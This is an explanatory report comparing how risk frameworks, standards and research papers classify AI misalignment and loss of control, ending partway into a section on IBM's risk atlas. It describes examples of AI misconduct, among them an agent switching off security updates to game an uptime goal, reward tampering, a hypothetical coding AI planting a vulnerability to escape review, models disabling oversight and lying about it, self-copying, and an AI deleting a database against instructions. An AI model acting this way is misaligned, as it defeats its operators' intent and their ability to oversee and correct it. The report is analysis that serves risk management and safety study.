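# How organisational risk frameworks classify AI misalignment and loss of control

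## What are misalignment, loss of control and a risk framework?

An AI risk framework is a published scheme for identifying, sorting and managing what can go wrong with artificial intelligence. Standards bodies, security agencies, legislators, academics and AI companies write them. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) cites a count by MIT's FutureTech research group, which found at least 74. A framework may cover misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals or acts in ways that its developers or users did not intend, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

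Risk frameworks classify misalignment and loss of control quite differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, places loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary reliability problems. Six security agencies treat misalignment as a cybersecurity matter in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, classifies neither, because it requires impact assessments without naming any risk categories (*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, 2026). Some of these differences reflect real disagreement about AI, and some arise because AI researchers and risk managers have separate vocabularies that share a few words.

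### The AI researcher's terms

One example can explain most of the terms. Guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describes an AI system that an operator tells to maximise a server's uptime, the share of time that the server is running. Security updates require reboots, which reduce uptime, so the system turns the updates off. The example in the guidance ends there, but suppose that some months later an intruder gets in through a flaw that one of the missing updates would have fixed.

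The system in this story is an AI agent, which means it plans and takes actions with tools, often without a person approving each step. This matters because a chatbot could only have recommended switching off the updates, and a person would have had to agree. The agent had a measurable goal, access to the server's settings and permission to change them.

The agent was also misaligned, at least in a small way. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system's tendency to act against what people intend or value, or against their norms, so the term describes a lasting disposition rather than a single incident. Under their definition, whose intentions count depends on the context; they may be the developer's, the user's, a community's or society's. Here they are plainly the operator's. The operator wrote "maximise uptime" and meant something like "keep this server running, safely".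 The agent followed the literal instruction in a way that defeated its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. It could do this without any secret plan. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda drawn up with more than 100 scientists and policymakers, defines alignment in terms of intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to fall on behaviour.

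If a dishonest employee told the agent to switch off the updates so that he could break in later, the server would end up in the same state, but the risk would be a different kind, called misuse. In misuse, a person intends harm and uses the AI to cause it.

A malfunction is a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. The uptime agent malfunctioned even though it followed its instruction perfectly, because nobody intended the result. Malfunction is a broader category than misalignment because it also includes cases where a software bug stops the updates and the system's objective plays no part. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call these cases "pure malfunctions" to distinguish them from misalignment.

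*Risk Decomposition*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, divides risks by who or what is responsible. It attributes misuse to people and misalignment to problems in the machine learning process or the AI's design. A third group, systemic risk, covers harms that arise when AI interacts with the economy or politics and responsibility is spread over many actors. The chapter acknowledges that the categories can blur. They blur even in the uptime case, where the agent found the loophole, but a person wrote the careless objective and the same person or another gave the agent access to the update settings.

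Loss of control is a much bigger claim than misalignment. Bengio and colleagues define it as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, though other definitions are less strict. The uptime agent falls far short of this definition because an administrator who notices the problem can quickly turn the updates back on and rewrite the objective. To cause loss of control in this sense, the agent would have to be able to evade oversight and defeat attempts to shut it down, and it would have to use those abilities.

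An AI can be misaligned while people remain in control of it, and people can lose control without misalignment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption would make people lose control even if no AI gained it, and Stix and colleagues count pure malfunctions among the possible triggers. Bengio and colleagues also describe passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control because they rely so heavily on AI for important decisions. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but a framework that covers one risk doesn't necessarily cover the other.

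### The risk manager's terms

Risk managers define risk more broadly than most people do. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard known as ISO 31000, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. For example, *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a sample list of risks that includes the chance of saving money by moving personnel systems to the cloud. Bengio and colleagues define risk more narrowly, as the probability and severity of a harm.

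The word "objectives" also matters, because the ISO standard is about risks that organisations face. A company using it would first ask how a data breach affects its own aims. Harm to the customers whose data leaked counts when it affects those aims, for instance because the company has promised to protect them or fears a fine. A researcher worried about AI and humanity is asking about losses to people outside the company.

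According to ISO, people usually express a risk through four things: its sources, the potential events, their consequences and their likelihood. A risk source is an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. An event is a change in circumstances, and a consequence is an outcome of the event that affects objectives. Applied to the server:

- The source is the objective, "maximise uptime".
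- The event is that the agent disables the security updates.
- The consequence is the later breach.

This account is simpler than the standard's. The phrase "in combination" allows for a second source, here the agent's permission to change update settings, without which the bad objective would have been harmless. ISO also notes that an event can itself be a risk source. The operator sees the disabled updates as the event, but a security analyst who has never heard of the agent sees the unpatched server as the risk source. Consequences can also cascade, as when the breach leads to stolen data, which leads to lawsuits. Where the chain starts and stops depends on who is looking at it and what they are responsible for.

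Lists of the sources of risk vary too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that AI standards name sources such as a complex environment, hardware problems, lack of transparency and technology that is not ready for the job, while NIST's profile for generative AI adds human behaviour, including misuse. In the paper's view, the most advanced systems bring further sources of their own.

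The remaining terms concern what a company does once it has spotted a risk. A risk taxonomy is an ordered set of categories for sorting risks. Companies can start from an external one to check whether they have missed anything. A risk register is the company's own working list of risks. For each entry, the company records, among other things, the likelihood (the estimated chance that the scenario will happen), the impact (how much it would matter) and the risk owner (the person or team answerable for keeping the risk within the company's requirements). The company then takes measures to reduce the risk. In the server example, the obvious measure is to remove the agent's access to the update settings. The risk that remains is called the residual risk, and there is usually some. For example, the agent might leave the updates on but find a way to put off the reboots forever.

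Risk managers call those measures "controls", a word that AI safety researchers use differently. In the ISO standard, a control is a measure that maintains or modifies risk. Quinn and colleagues warn readers not to confuse the internal controls that management uses to steer an enterprise with the security controls that protect a computer system. For Bengio and colleagues, control is the ability to influence a system's behaviour, which includes adjusting or halting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the word for the activity of monitoring a system and stepping in where needed.

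"Loss of control" is even more confusing. Stix and colleagues found that the phrase can mean unauthorised access to personal information in cybersecurity and a car veering off the driver's intended path in road safety. In the server example, the company lost its security updates, which a risk manager would call a control, but the people in charge never lost their authority over the agent. A risk manager could therefore truthfully report a "loss of control", while someone who uses "control" to mean authority over the agent could truthfully deny it. Calling the protective measure a "safeguard" avoids this confusion and leaves "control" to mean authority over an AI.

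### One case, several categories

Anyone writing a framework has to decide whether to name a category after a risk's source, event or consequence. The server case could correctly go under misalignment, unauthorised system changes or data breaches, respectively. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners classify it by source, under "Goal misalignment and unintended behaviour", within a larger group of behaviour risks. It would have fitted almost as well in their group for privilege risks, which covers agents with more access than they need.

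A register can also sort risks by their remedy. The categories in Quinn and colleagues' sample register are families of safeguards, so a stolen computer comes under "Physical and Environmental Protection". This scheme has an obvious category for missing updates but not for a badly chosen goal.

The choice can look like clerical work, but the category decides who owns the risk, how they measure it and which safeguards they consider. In a typical company the server case might go like this:

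| Category names the | Likely owner | Likely measure | Safeguards that come to mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source: the objective | Team running the agent | How often the agent takes harmful shortcuts in tests | Better objective, more testing |
| Event: updates switched off | IT operations | Number of servers missing updates | Narrower permissions, alerts |
| Consequence: the breach | Head of security | Likelihood and cost of a breach | Separated networks, backups, insurance |

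A company that works only from the bottom row will buy good backups but leave the agent's objective unchanged. That agent, or another with a similar objective, can then find another shortcut.

The same choice helps explain why frameworks place misalignment and loss of control so far apart. Misalignment is a property of the AI and comes near the start of the chain. Loss of control is a later event, and it can have causes other than misalignment. So misalignment fits naturally in a list of sources, and loss of control in a list of outcomes.

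### Five families of framework

The frameworks are easier to compare in groups, by who wrote them and for what purpose.

Risk catalogues come mostly from researchers, who try to list everything that could go wrong. According to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, many of the general catalogues grew out of the need to label reports of AI incidents. They can be very detailed. One classification of harms, for example, has nine main categories and 69 subcategories.

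Management standards, such as ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 42001, describe how an organisation should manage risk, whatever the risks are. They overlap somewhat with the catalogues. NIST, for example, also writes guidance of this kind, but its profile for generative AI lists 12 risk categories, including confabulation (confident false statements) and environmental impacts.

Security lists help defenders anticipate attacks. Well-known ones include ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, and the top-ten list for language model applications from OWASP, a software security community. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) notes that ATLAS concentrates on malicious intent and largely leaves out unintended behaviour by the AI itself. The server case involves no attacker until the last step, so defenders relying on a list of that type would be slow to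 catch it. The six agencies' guidance is similar but broader, covering both outside threats and risks from an agent's own behaviour.

AI developers write their own policies, which Bengio and colleagues call Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. These policies typically consist of if-then commitments, in which the company promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. They are written for the company building the model, so they are less useful to a business that only runs an agent on its servers.

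The last family is laws, which impose duties. The EU AI Act bans some practices and sets requirements for uses that it classes as high-risk. California's Senate Bill 53, as Stix and colleagues describe it, counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI must identify and report. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a non-binding companion to the Act, classes loss of control as a "systemic risk". The Act uses that term for high-impact risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, while Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that come from the way AI changes organisations and society. They class loss of control as a malfunction, not a systemic risk.

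## How does technical research divide these risks?

Technical researchers usually divide misalignment by mechanism, meaning how an AI comes to do something nobody wanted. They divide loss of control mostly by its results, such as how much damage it does and whether people can recover. They broadly agree on the mechanisms of misalignment, though not always on the names, but they disagree about what counts as loss of control.

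### The mechanisms of misalignment

Specification gaming, which is what the uptime agent did, starts with a flawed objective. In reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it for good results, the problem was for a long time mainly a theoretical curiosity, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). It has since become a more practical concern. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers got better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. The feedback rewarded persuasiveness when it should have rewarded accuracy.

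Models that learn small ways to game their reward can also move on to more serious ones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which models could earn reward through flattery. Some of them occasionally went on to tamper with the code that set their reward. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed results of this kind in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* and found that the tampering was rare but persisted despite standard countermeasures. They rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", which on their scale means supporting evidence exists but has serious weaknesses.

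Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when every reward in training goes to the right behaviour. In the best-known example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead. During training, going to that spot had earned the same reward as collecting the coin, so the rewards didn't favour either goal.

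Shah and colleagues say that in specification gaming the specification is wrong, while in goal misgeneralisation it is consistent with more than one goal. Specification gaming therefore calls for better judgement of the AI's outputs, and goal misgeneralisation for a wider range of training situations. Not everyone separates the terms, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and near-synonyms of reward hacking.

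The idea of goal misgeneralisation dates from about 2022. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied where the unintended goals come from. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a small maze, then retrained copies to find a different object, which gave them 108 agents. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, some in colours and shapes the agent had never encountered, and counted how often it reached each object first.

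The agents' choices were mostly consistent. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of new pairings. The agents also kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second, rather than simply going for whatever they had most recently learned to find. Reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably. These were simple agents in toy mazes, so the numbers won't carry over to a commercial chatbot. But commercial models also go through several training stages, and the experiment suggests that checking only the last stage could miss an earlier goal.

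Agents can also drift from their original objective during long tasks. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models often inherited this drift when they continued from the record of a weaker agent's work. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. This is a problem for a company that passes unfinished jobs from a cheap model to a better one.

Scheming requires an AI to have a wrong goal and hide what it is doing. Shah and colleagues are most concerned about a version called deceptive alignment, in which an AI pursues a long-term goal that it "knows" people don't share and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it. Their example is an AI that writes software and earns a reward whenever its changes go live. It learns the goal of getting changes deployed rather than writing good code. At first it takes shortcuts only where reviewers are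 unlikely to notice. As the developers come to trust it, they give it more permissions and check it less. It then slips in a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review.

That scenario requires a flawed reward that can be gamed, a misgeneralised long-term goal, and the ability to plan. In 2025 Shah and colleagues thought that AI systems would very likely become able to plan and that flawed rewards were hard to avoid. They were least sure about the long-term goal, because they had not yet seen misgeneralisation produce one.

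Experiments have produced parts of this behaviour. In one that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. One objection is that the instruction practically invited this. Uuk and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the whole field, that a model under artificial prompting may be reproducing a familiar pattern rather than deceiving anyone in pursuit of a goal. They had more evidence on strategic deception than on any other property they assessed, but rated it only "weakly plausible".

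An AI can pursue resources and self-preservation as means to other goals, which researchers call instrumental convergence. The software-writing AI could try to stay running without valuing its own existence, because it can't deploy any more changes once someone switches it off. Extra permissions would also help it with almost any goal. Shah and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro on the subject. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) traces the general fear to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

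The evidence for self-preservation and autonomous replication is thinner. Bengio and colleagues mention a laboratory study in which researchers presented a model with code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as its own, and the model copied them to new servers. Uuk and colleagues rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", but called autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies of it they assessed had conflicting results.

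These ratings measure the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies on whether each measured what it was meant to, covered the whole property and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory. None did well on the last point. Perhaps no study of the most dangerous abilities can, since a fully realistic test of whether an AI can escape would itself be dangerous. The newest models in the review date from mid-2025 and are well behind those in use at the end of 2026.

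The review and the international report differ on situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues write that models now regularly recognise evaluation prompts as tests, while Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness "weakly implausible". Much of the difference comes from measurement. Uuk and colleagues doubted that the studies reporting situational awareness could distinguish self-knowledge from memorised facts, and they acknowledge that more generous scoring could reverse their rating. Their result is therefore a poor reason to assume that a current model can't recognise a test.

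### Four areas and the tests between them

Shah and colleagues also offer a broader division, which groups risks by the defences they call for. It has four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm without knowing that it will.
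- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and no single one of them is at fault.

A case is misuse if the user intended harm. If the user didn't, it is misalignment when the AI "knew" that its output would cause harm the developer didn't want. If the AI didn't "know", the case is a mistake when the harm follows from a short run of outputs, and a structural problem when the harm builds up slowly enough that people could in principle have stepped in.

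This distinction depends heavily on the word "knew", which Shah and colleagues use very loosely. They ask whether the reason for the harm lies in the AI or its training (an intrinsic reason) or only in the outside world (an extrinsic one). If an AI jokes about death to a user at a funeral that nobody told it about, the reason is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake. An AI that rejects loan applications from a minority group because of a bias it learned in training is misaligned, because the reason is intrinsic, even though the AI has no plan and may be unable to report the bias.

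Many people would call the loan case discrimination without considering misalignment. The uptime agent is harder to classify. It was misaligned if it had the information that switching off updates would expose the server and that nobody would want this, but it made a mistake if it lacked some crucial fact about the server. An investigator couldn't tell which from the disabled updates alone.

Shah and colleagues state that their areas are "not a categorization", since they overlap and leave gaps. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, which would involve both misalignment and misuse. Shah and colleagues would apply the defences for both. This approach is sensible for engineers choosing defences but less helpful to someone who has to file each risk in one place.

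Shah and colleagues also divide loss of control between two categories. They classify an AI that actively escapes human control as misalignment, and a gradual handover of political and economic responsibilities as a structural risk. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They leave mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering should handle most of them, and structural risks because a developer can rarely fix them alone.

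Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, likewise treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, but describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a single area. The dimensions include intent, competency (whether the AI succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do), whether several agents are involved, and whether the harm reaches outsiders. Chin then traces each risk from a hazard through an event to a consequence, a sequence similar to the risk manager's chain. This method preserves detail that a single label would lose, but makes the description much longer.

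### What counts as loss of control?

Stix and colleagues reviewed the definitions of loss of control in 2025 and found no consensus. Some researchers reserve the term for AI that is more intelligent than people, or for superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Definitions also differ on whether people must lose control or oversight. Someone who can't follow what an AI is doing has lost oversight but may still be able to unplug it.

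The other disagreement is over whether a loss of control still counts if people could recover from it. The two definitions that Stix and colleagues examined most closely, chosen because large groups of experts had negotiated each one, differ on this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers people becoming unable to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not the loss is permanent. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* required AI systems to be outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control".

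Stix and colleagues cite a coding AI that deleted a company's entire production database after explicit instructions not to change anything. A literal reading of the EU code would count this as loss of control, because the users had failed to direct the AI reliably. The report's definition, under which loss of control has not yet happened, would exclude the case because people could easily regain control.

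Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters of the EU code meant to include such cases. The code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and one deleted database doesn't have that impact. This is a reasonable reading of the whole document, but it relies on the surrounding text to narrow a broadly worded definition.

They also found it unclear whether the report's phrase "no clear path" included cases where people could regain control, but only with great difficulty and expense. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues use a definition that covers cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly. They also explicitly separate loss of control from present-day cases of AI behaving in unintended ways, so the deleted database still falls outside the definition. The revision made the report clearer but brought it no closer to the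 EU code.

Other documents haven't converged on the new wording. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the phrase "no clear path". *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, quotes a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology under which control is lost when the operator can no longer prevent or limit unwanted outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state. The same paper quotes an AI policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date", and it treats a chatbot bypassing one of its guardrails as technically a loss of control event.

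### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research responded by dividing loss of control into degrees, based on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more damage and to halt the damage already under way. It doesn't include how hard it is to repair what has already broken.

The mildest degree is deviation, such as the deleted database, which causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. In one published scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, which severely slows hospitals and ports. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction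 as the main example.

To see which degrees researchers had in mind, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss of control scenarios. They kept the 12 whose economic cost they could estimate. Of these, eight were bounded, four were strict and none were deviations. The lower boundary is about $1.4 billion, which is a threshold the US government used in 2011 to identify national-level events, adjusted for inflation. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and its position on the graph is only illustrative.

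The graph plots severity against persistence, but Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both axes. All 12 scenarios therefore lie on a diagonal line, and the graph could not correctly place a disaster that was severe but brief. Stix and colleagues consider the two measures roughly equivalent for these scenarios and acknowledge that cost may not be the perfect proxy. Uuk and colleagues, summarising the scheme, describe bounded loss of control as severe but not persistent, which doesn't match Apollo's own description of it as difficult to contain.

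The absence of deviations is also weaker evidence than it appears. Stix and colleagues infer from it that researchers don't use "loss of control" for small events, but they had selected works about the implications of future AI progress, which are unlikely to discuss events as small as a deleted database. They also dropped 28 scenarios that were too vague to quantify. Half of the remaining estimates came from their own rough calculations, and they note that extinction may be over-represented because it is unusually easy to quantify. The three degrees are useful as vocabulary, but the graph does little to show where the boundaries between them should lie.

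Applying the schemes to the same cases shows how far apart they are:

| Case | Shah and colleagues | EU code, read literally | International report, 2026 | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI deletes a database against instructions | Misalignment or mistake | Loss of control | Not loss of control | Deviation |
| AI locks administrators out of critical systems | Misalignment, if the AI "knew" | Loss of control | Loss of control, if recovery is costly enough | Bounded |
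| Society slowly becomes unable to manage without AI | Structural risk | Unclear | Passive loss of control, mostly outside its main discussion | Outside the review |

### Losing control when no AI has taken it

Definitions built around a runaway AI work least well for the last row of the table. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* instead defines control in terms of people, as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them when success isn't guaranteed anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens whatever anyone does.

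Control in this sense requires four things. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the paper calls requisite variety. Finally, the goals of different parts of an organisation must fit together reasonably well.

AI can damage any of these without gaining control of anything. For example, a court might receive a flood of AI-generated fake evidence. The judges may have good goals and procedures, but they no longer have the capacity to check everything, so they lose some control over the outcome of trials. The AI systems involved may not even be misaligned, since each could have produced exactly what its user requested.

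The approach is useful to companies because it directs attention to what people need to keep doing as well as to what the AI might do. But it is also extremely broad. The paper accepts that loss of control in its sense has existed for a long time, and by the same reasoning a company whose main supplier goes bankrupt has also lost some control. Companies need to subdivide such a broad category before they can assign it to an owner.

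### Accidental and adversarial loss of control

Gruetzemacher divides loss of control by the response it requires. He adopts the 2026 international definition, which covers two cases. If regaining control would be impossible, a response plan is useless, and the only option is to prevent the situation by making society more resilient. If regaining control would be extremely costly, people need a plan, and the right one depends on whether the loss is adversarial or accidental.

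In adversarial loss of control, an AI intentionally undermines human control. It can adapt to whatever people try, so Gruetzemacher recommends escalating measures, with people authorising each step. They might begin by monitoring more closely and isolating particular systems. If that fails, they could shut down networks and cut off the AI's computing power. At the extreme, they would shut down power and industrial production, and accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse.

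Accidental loss of control comes from the way systems interact. For instance, many AI agents might compete for the same resource so quickly that they exhaust it before anyone can intervene. The agents don't resist intervention, and breaking the connection between them ends the problem. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends installing automatic circuit breakers in advance, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. They range from a kill switch in one organisation to coordinated shutdowns across several countries.

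The distinction also affects recovery. After an accident, engineers may only have to disable the mechanism that let the agents interact before restarting everything. An adversarial AI might have left dormant copies of itself on other machines, so people could lose control again if they restore power and networks too early.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the types overlap, and responders may not know at first which one they face. He classes gradual dependence as accidental, but it fits that type less easily because a circuit breaker works best on a sudden failure in a system that people can safely stop. If a society has spent twenty years losing the skills to run its power grid without AI, tripping the breaker would cause a blackout.

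## Where do AI risk catalogues put misalignment and loss of control?

Risk catalogues cover everything from biased hiring software to the carbon emissions of data centres, so each has only a few entries on misalignment and loss of control. Their compilers disagree about where those entries belong. The largest catalogue, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spreads them across at least four categories. IBM and the consulting firm EY each put misalignment in one place, but also include things there that researchers would call something else. Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, separates the technical failures of AI agents from people's loss of control over AI, but its public version covers only the technical failures.

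### How MIT built its repository

The AI Risk Repository is a database of previously identified risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues took its 1,725 entries from 74 documents (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2026). In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a large index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for English-language work that combined AI, risk and a word such as "taxonomy" or "framework". They also followed citations in both directions and asked experts for suggestions, which brought the total to 17,288 records.

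They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learns from reviewers' choices and shows the most promising papers first. One sign that they could stop was a run of 50 irrelevant papers. The software once ranked a paper they already knew to be important several thousand places down, so they switched to a different model, which placed it in the first two results. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43, and have since added 31 more that other people recommended.

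The repository's selection rules exclude documents about a single industry or a single category of risk. Applied strictly, the second rule would exclude a paper that only classifies kinds of loss of control, such as Apollo Research's. It wasn't always applied strictly, since one of the 74 documents covers only risks from several AI systems interacting. Still, the repository mostly reflects how general surveys of AI risk treat misalignment, and specialists may divide it differently.

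Five of the researchers copied each document's categories and subcategories into the database in their original wording. A heading such as "Privacy risks" can therefore count as one entry and each item under it as another. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* also points out that equivalent risks from different documents remain separate entries. The database therefore contains 1,725 descriptions but fewer distinct risks.

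The database grew from about 770 entries in its first version in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in version 4 in December 2025 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025).

Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries by revising two existing classifications until the entries fitted. For the types of harm, they started with a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks. Its six areas included misinformation and malicious uses, but none suited failures of AI safety. These failures were among the most common entries that didn't fit, so the researchers added a seventh domain for them. It is now the largest, with 26% of the classified entries.

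Usually one person classified each entry, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether outsiders would classify the entries the same way. They classified 1,480 entries by cause and 1,506 by domain. Most of the entries they left unclassified were too vague or weren't really risks.

### Sorting by cause

MIT's causal taxonomy records three things about each risk:

- **Entity:** whether a person or an AI causes it. The sources blame AI in 42% of entries and people in 38%. The rest are unclear or involve both.
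- **Intent:** whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%.
- **Timing:** whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Some 62% of entries concern AI already in use, and only 13% concern the period before.

These labels can be hard to apply to cases like the uptime agent, which turned off security updates to avoid reboots. The entity is probably the AI, although a person wrote the careless objective. Intent depends on whose goal the coder considers. Turning off updates could be expected to reduce reboots, which makes the action intentional under the agent's goal, but the operator didn't expect an unprotected server. Slattery and colleagues followed the exact wording of each source and tried not to infer what its author meant, so two descriptions of the same incident could get different labels.

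Timing creates a similar problem for misalignment that begins during training and causes harm during use. Risks that span both periods go under "Other", together with risks with no stated timing.

The combinations are more informative than the separate totals. The most common, at 18% of entries, is misuse, in which a person intentionally causes harm with a deployed AI. In 14% of entries, a deployed AI causes harm unintentionally, and in 5% it does so intentionally, which is the combination closest to scheming. These percentages measure how often people have written about each combination, which may be quite different from how often it happens. The repository contains no estimates of likelihood or severity.

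### One subject in four subdomains

MIT's domain taxonomy has seven domains:

1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors and misuse
5. Human-computer interaction
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

They contain 24 subdomains, none of which has "loss of control" as its name. Most of what researchers mean by misalignment and loss of control falls into four of them:

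| Subdomain | Typical contents | Share of entries | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation, resisting shutdown | 7% | 49% |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Deception, hacking, self-replication | 5% | 26% |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | Failed coordination, conflict or collusion between AI systems | 3% | 7% |
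| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | People delegating key decisions and losing skills or independence | 3% | 34% |

Misalignment is a standard topic in surveys of AI risk, but usually a small part of them. Nearly half the documents have at least one entry in category 7.1, though these make up only 7% of all entries. That is roughly 100 entries, or an average of about three for each document that covers the subject.

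Subdomain 7.1 covers more than its title, "Pursuing its own goals", suggests. Its full description includes any AI that acts against the goals of its designers or users, so the uptime agent belongs there even though it had no agenda of its own. The subdomain also includes AI systems that evade human control, which makes it the main category for active loss of control as well as for misalignment.

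Dangerous capabilities have a separate heading (7.2) because they don't require misalignment. A criminal can use an AI's hacking skills, as can the AI itself if it is misaligned. But Slattery and colleagues mention a scenario in which such capabilities alone are enough to cause loss of control, so an entry about an escaping AI could reasonably go under either heading.

The project's descriptions differ on how misaligned behaviour and dangerous capabilities are related. According to the published paper, misaligned behaviour may result in an AI using dangerous capabilities, while the repository's web page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, says that misaligned behaviour may result from an AI using them. The paper's version makes more sense, because being able to deceive people doesn't give an AI a reason to do it. The paper and the web page also number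 two of the misuse subdomains in the opposite order, so a company that copies "4.2" into its records should copy the subdomain's name too.

Multi-agent risks (7.6) can arise even when every system works as its developer intended. Slattery and colleagues cite an example in which some driving models learned American conventions for giving way to emergency vehicles and others learned Indian ones. All the models had the goal of clearing a path, but together they blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios. This is close to what Gruetzemacher calls accidental loss of control. Only five documents in the repository cover multi-agent risks.

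Gradual loss of control belongs mainly in subdomain 5.2, two domains away from misalignment. The subdomain includes both organisations that hand over decisions to AI because their competitors do and individuals who rely on AI to choose their meals. In both cases, people stop exercising their own judgement, but a company needs very different safeguards for a board that can't overrule its AI than for an employee who can't choose a meal without AI.

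Chin's paper, for example, lists sudden and gradual loss of control separately among its six catastrophic risks. Slattery and colleagues coded the paper under 7.1, 5.2 and other subdomains that easily fit its remaining four risks, so they almost certainly put sudden loss of control in 7.1 and gradual loss of control in 5.2. Only three of the 74 documents have entries in all four subdomains.

Slattery and colleagues accept that autonomous weapons can escape their operators' control, but generally classify them as misuse because people choose to build and deploy them. An AI whose moral reasoning departs from human values can be classified under 7.3, lack of capability or robustness.

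The splits matter more because each entry gets only one subdomain, even if it fits several. The same limitation applies to real incidents in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026). The Navigator is a search tool that collects the risks, incidents and governance documents for the subdomain a user selects. A risk manager who selects 7.1 will get a useful page on misalignment but very little about gradual dependence on AI. Researchers have also used MIT's categories to code company filings, so the splits carry over into that work.

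### What IBM means by "misaligned actions"

IBM's AI Risk Atlas is a list of risks for companies considering using AI. Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Risk Atlas* that a company can go through the list, plan for the risks that apply to it, and document the ones that don't to show it considered them. They group risks by where they originate: input, inference (when the model is processing a request), output, or outside the technology. Each group contains "dimensions" such as fairness and explainability. IBM has since added risks specific to AI agents.

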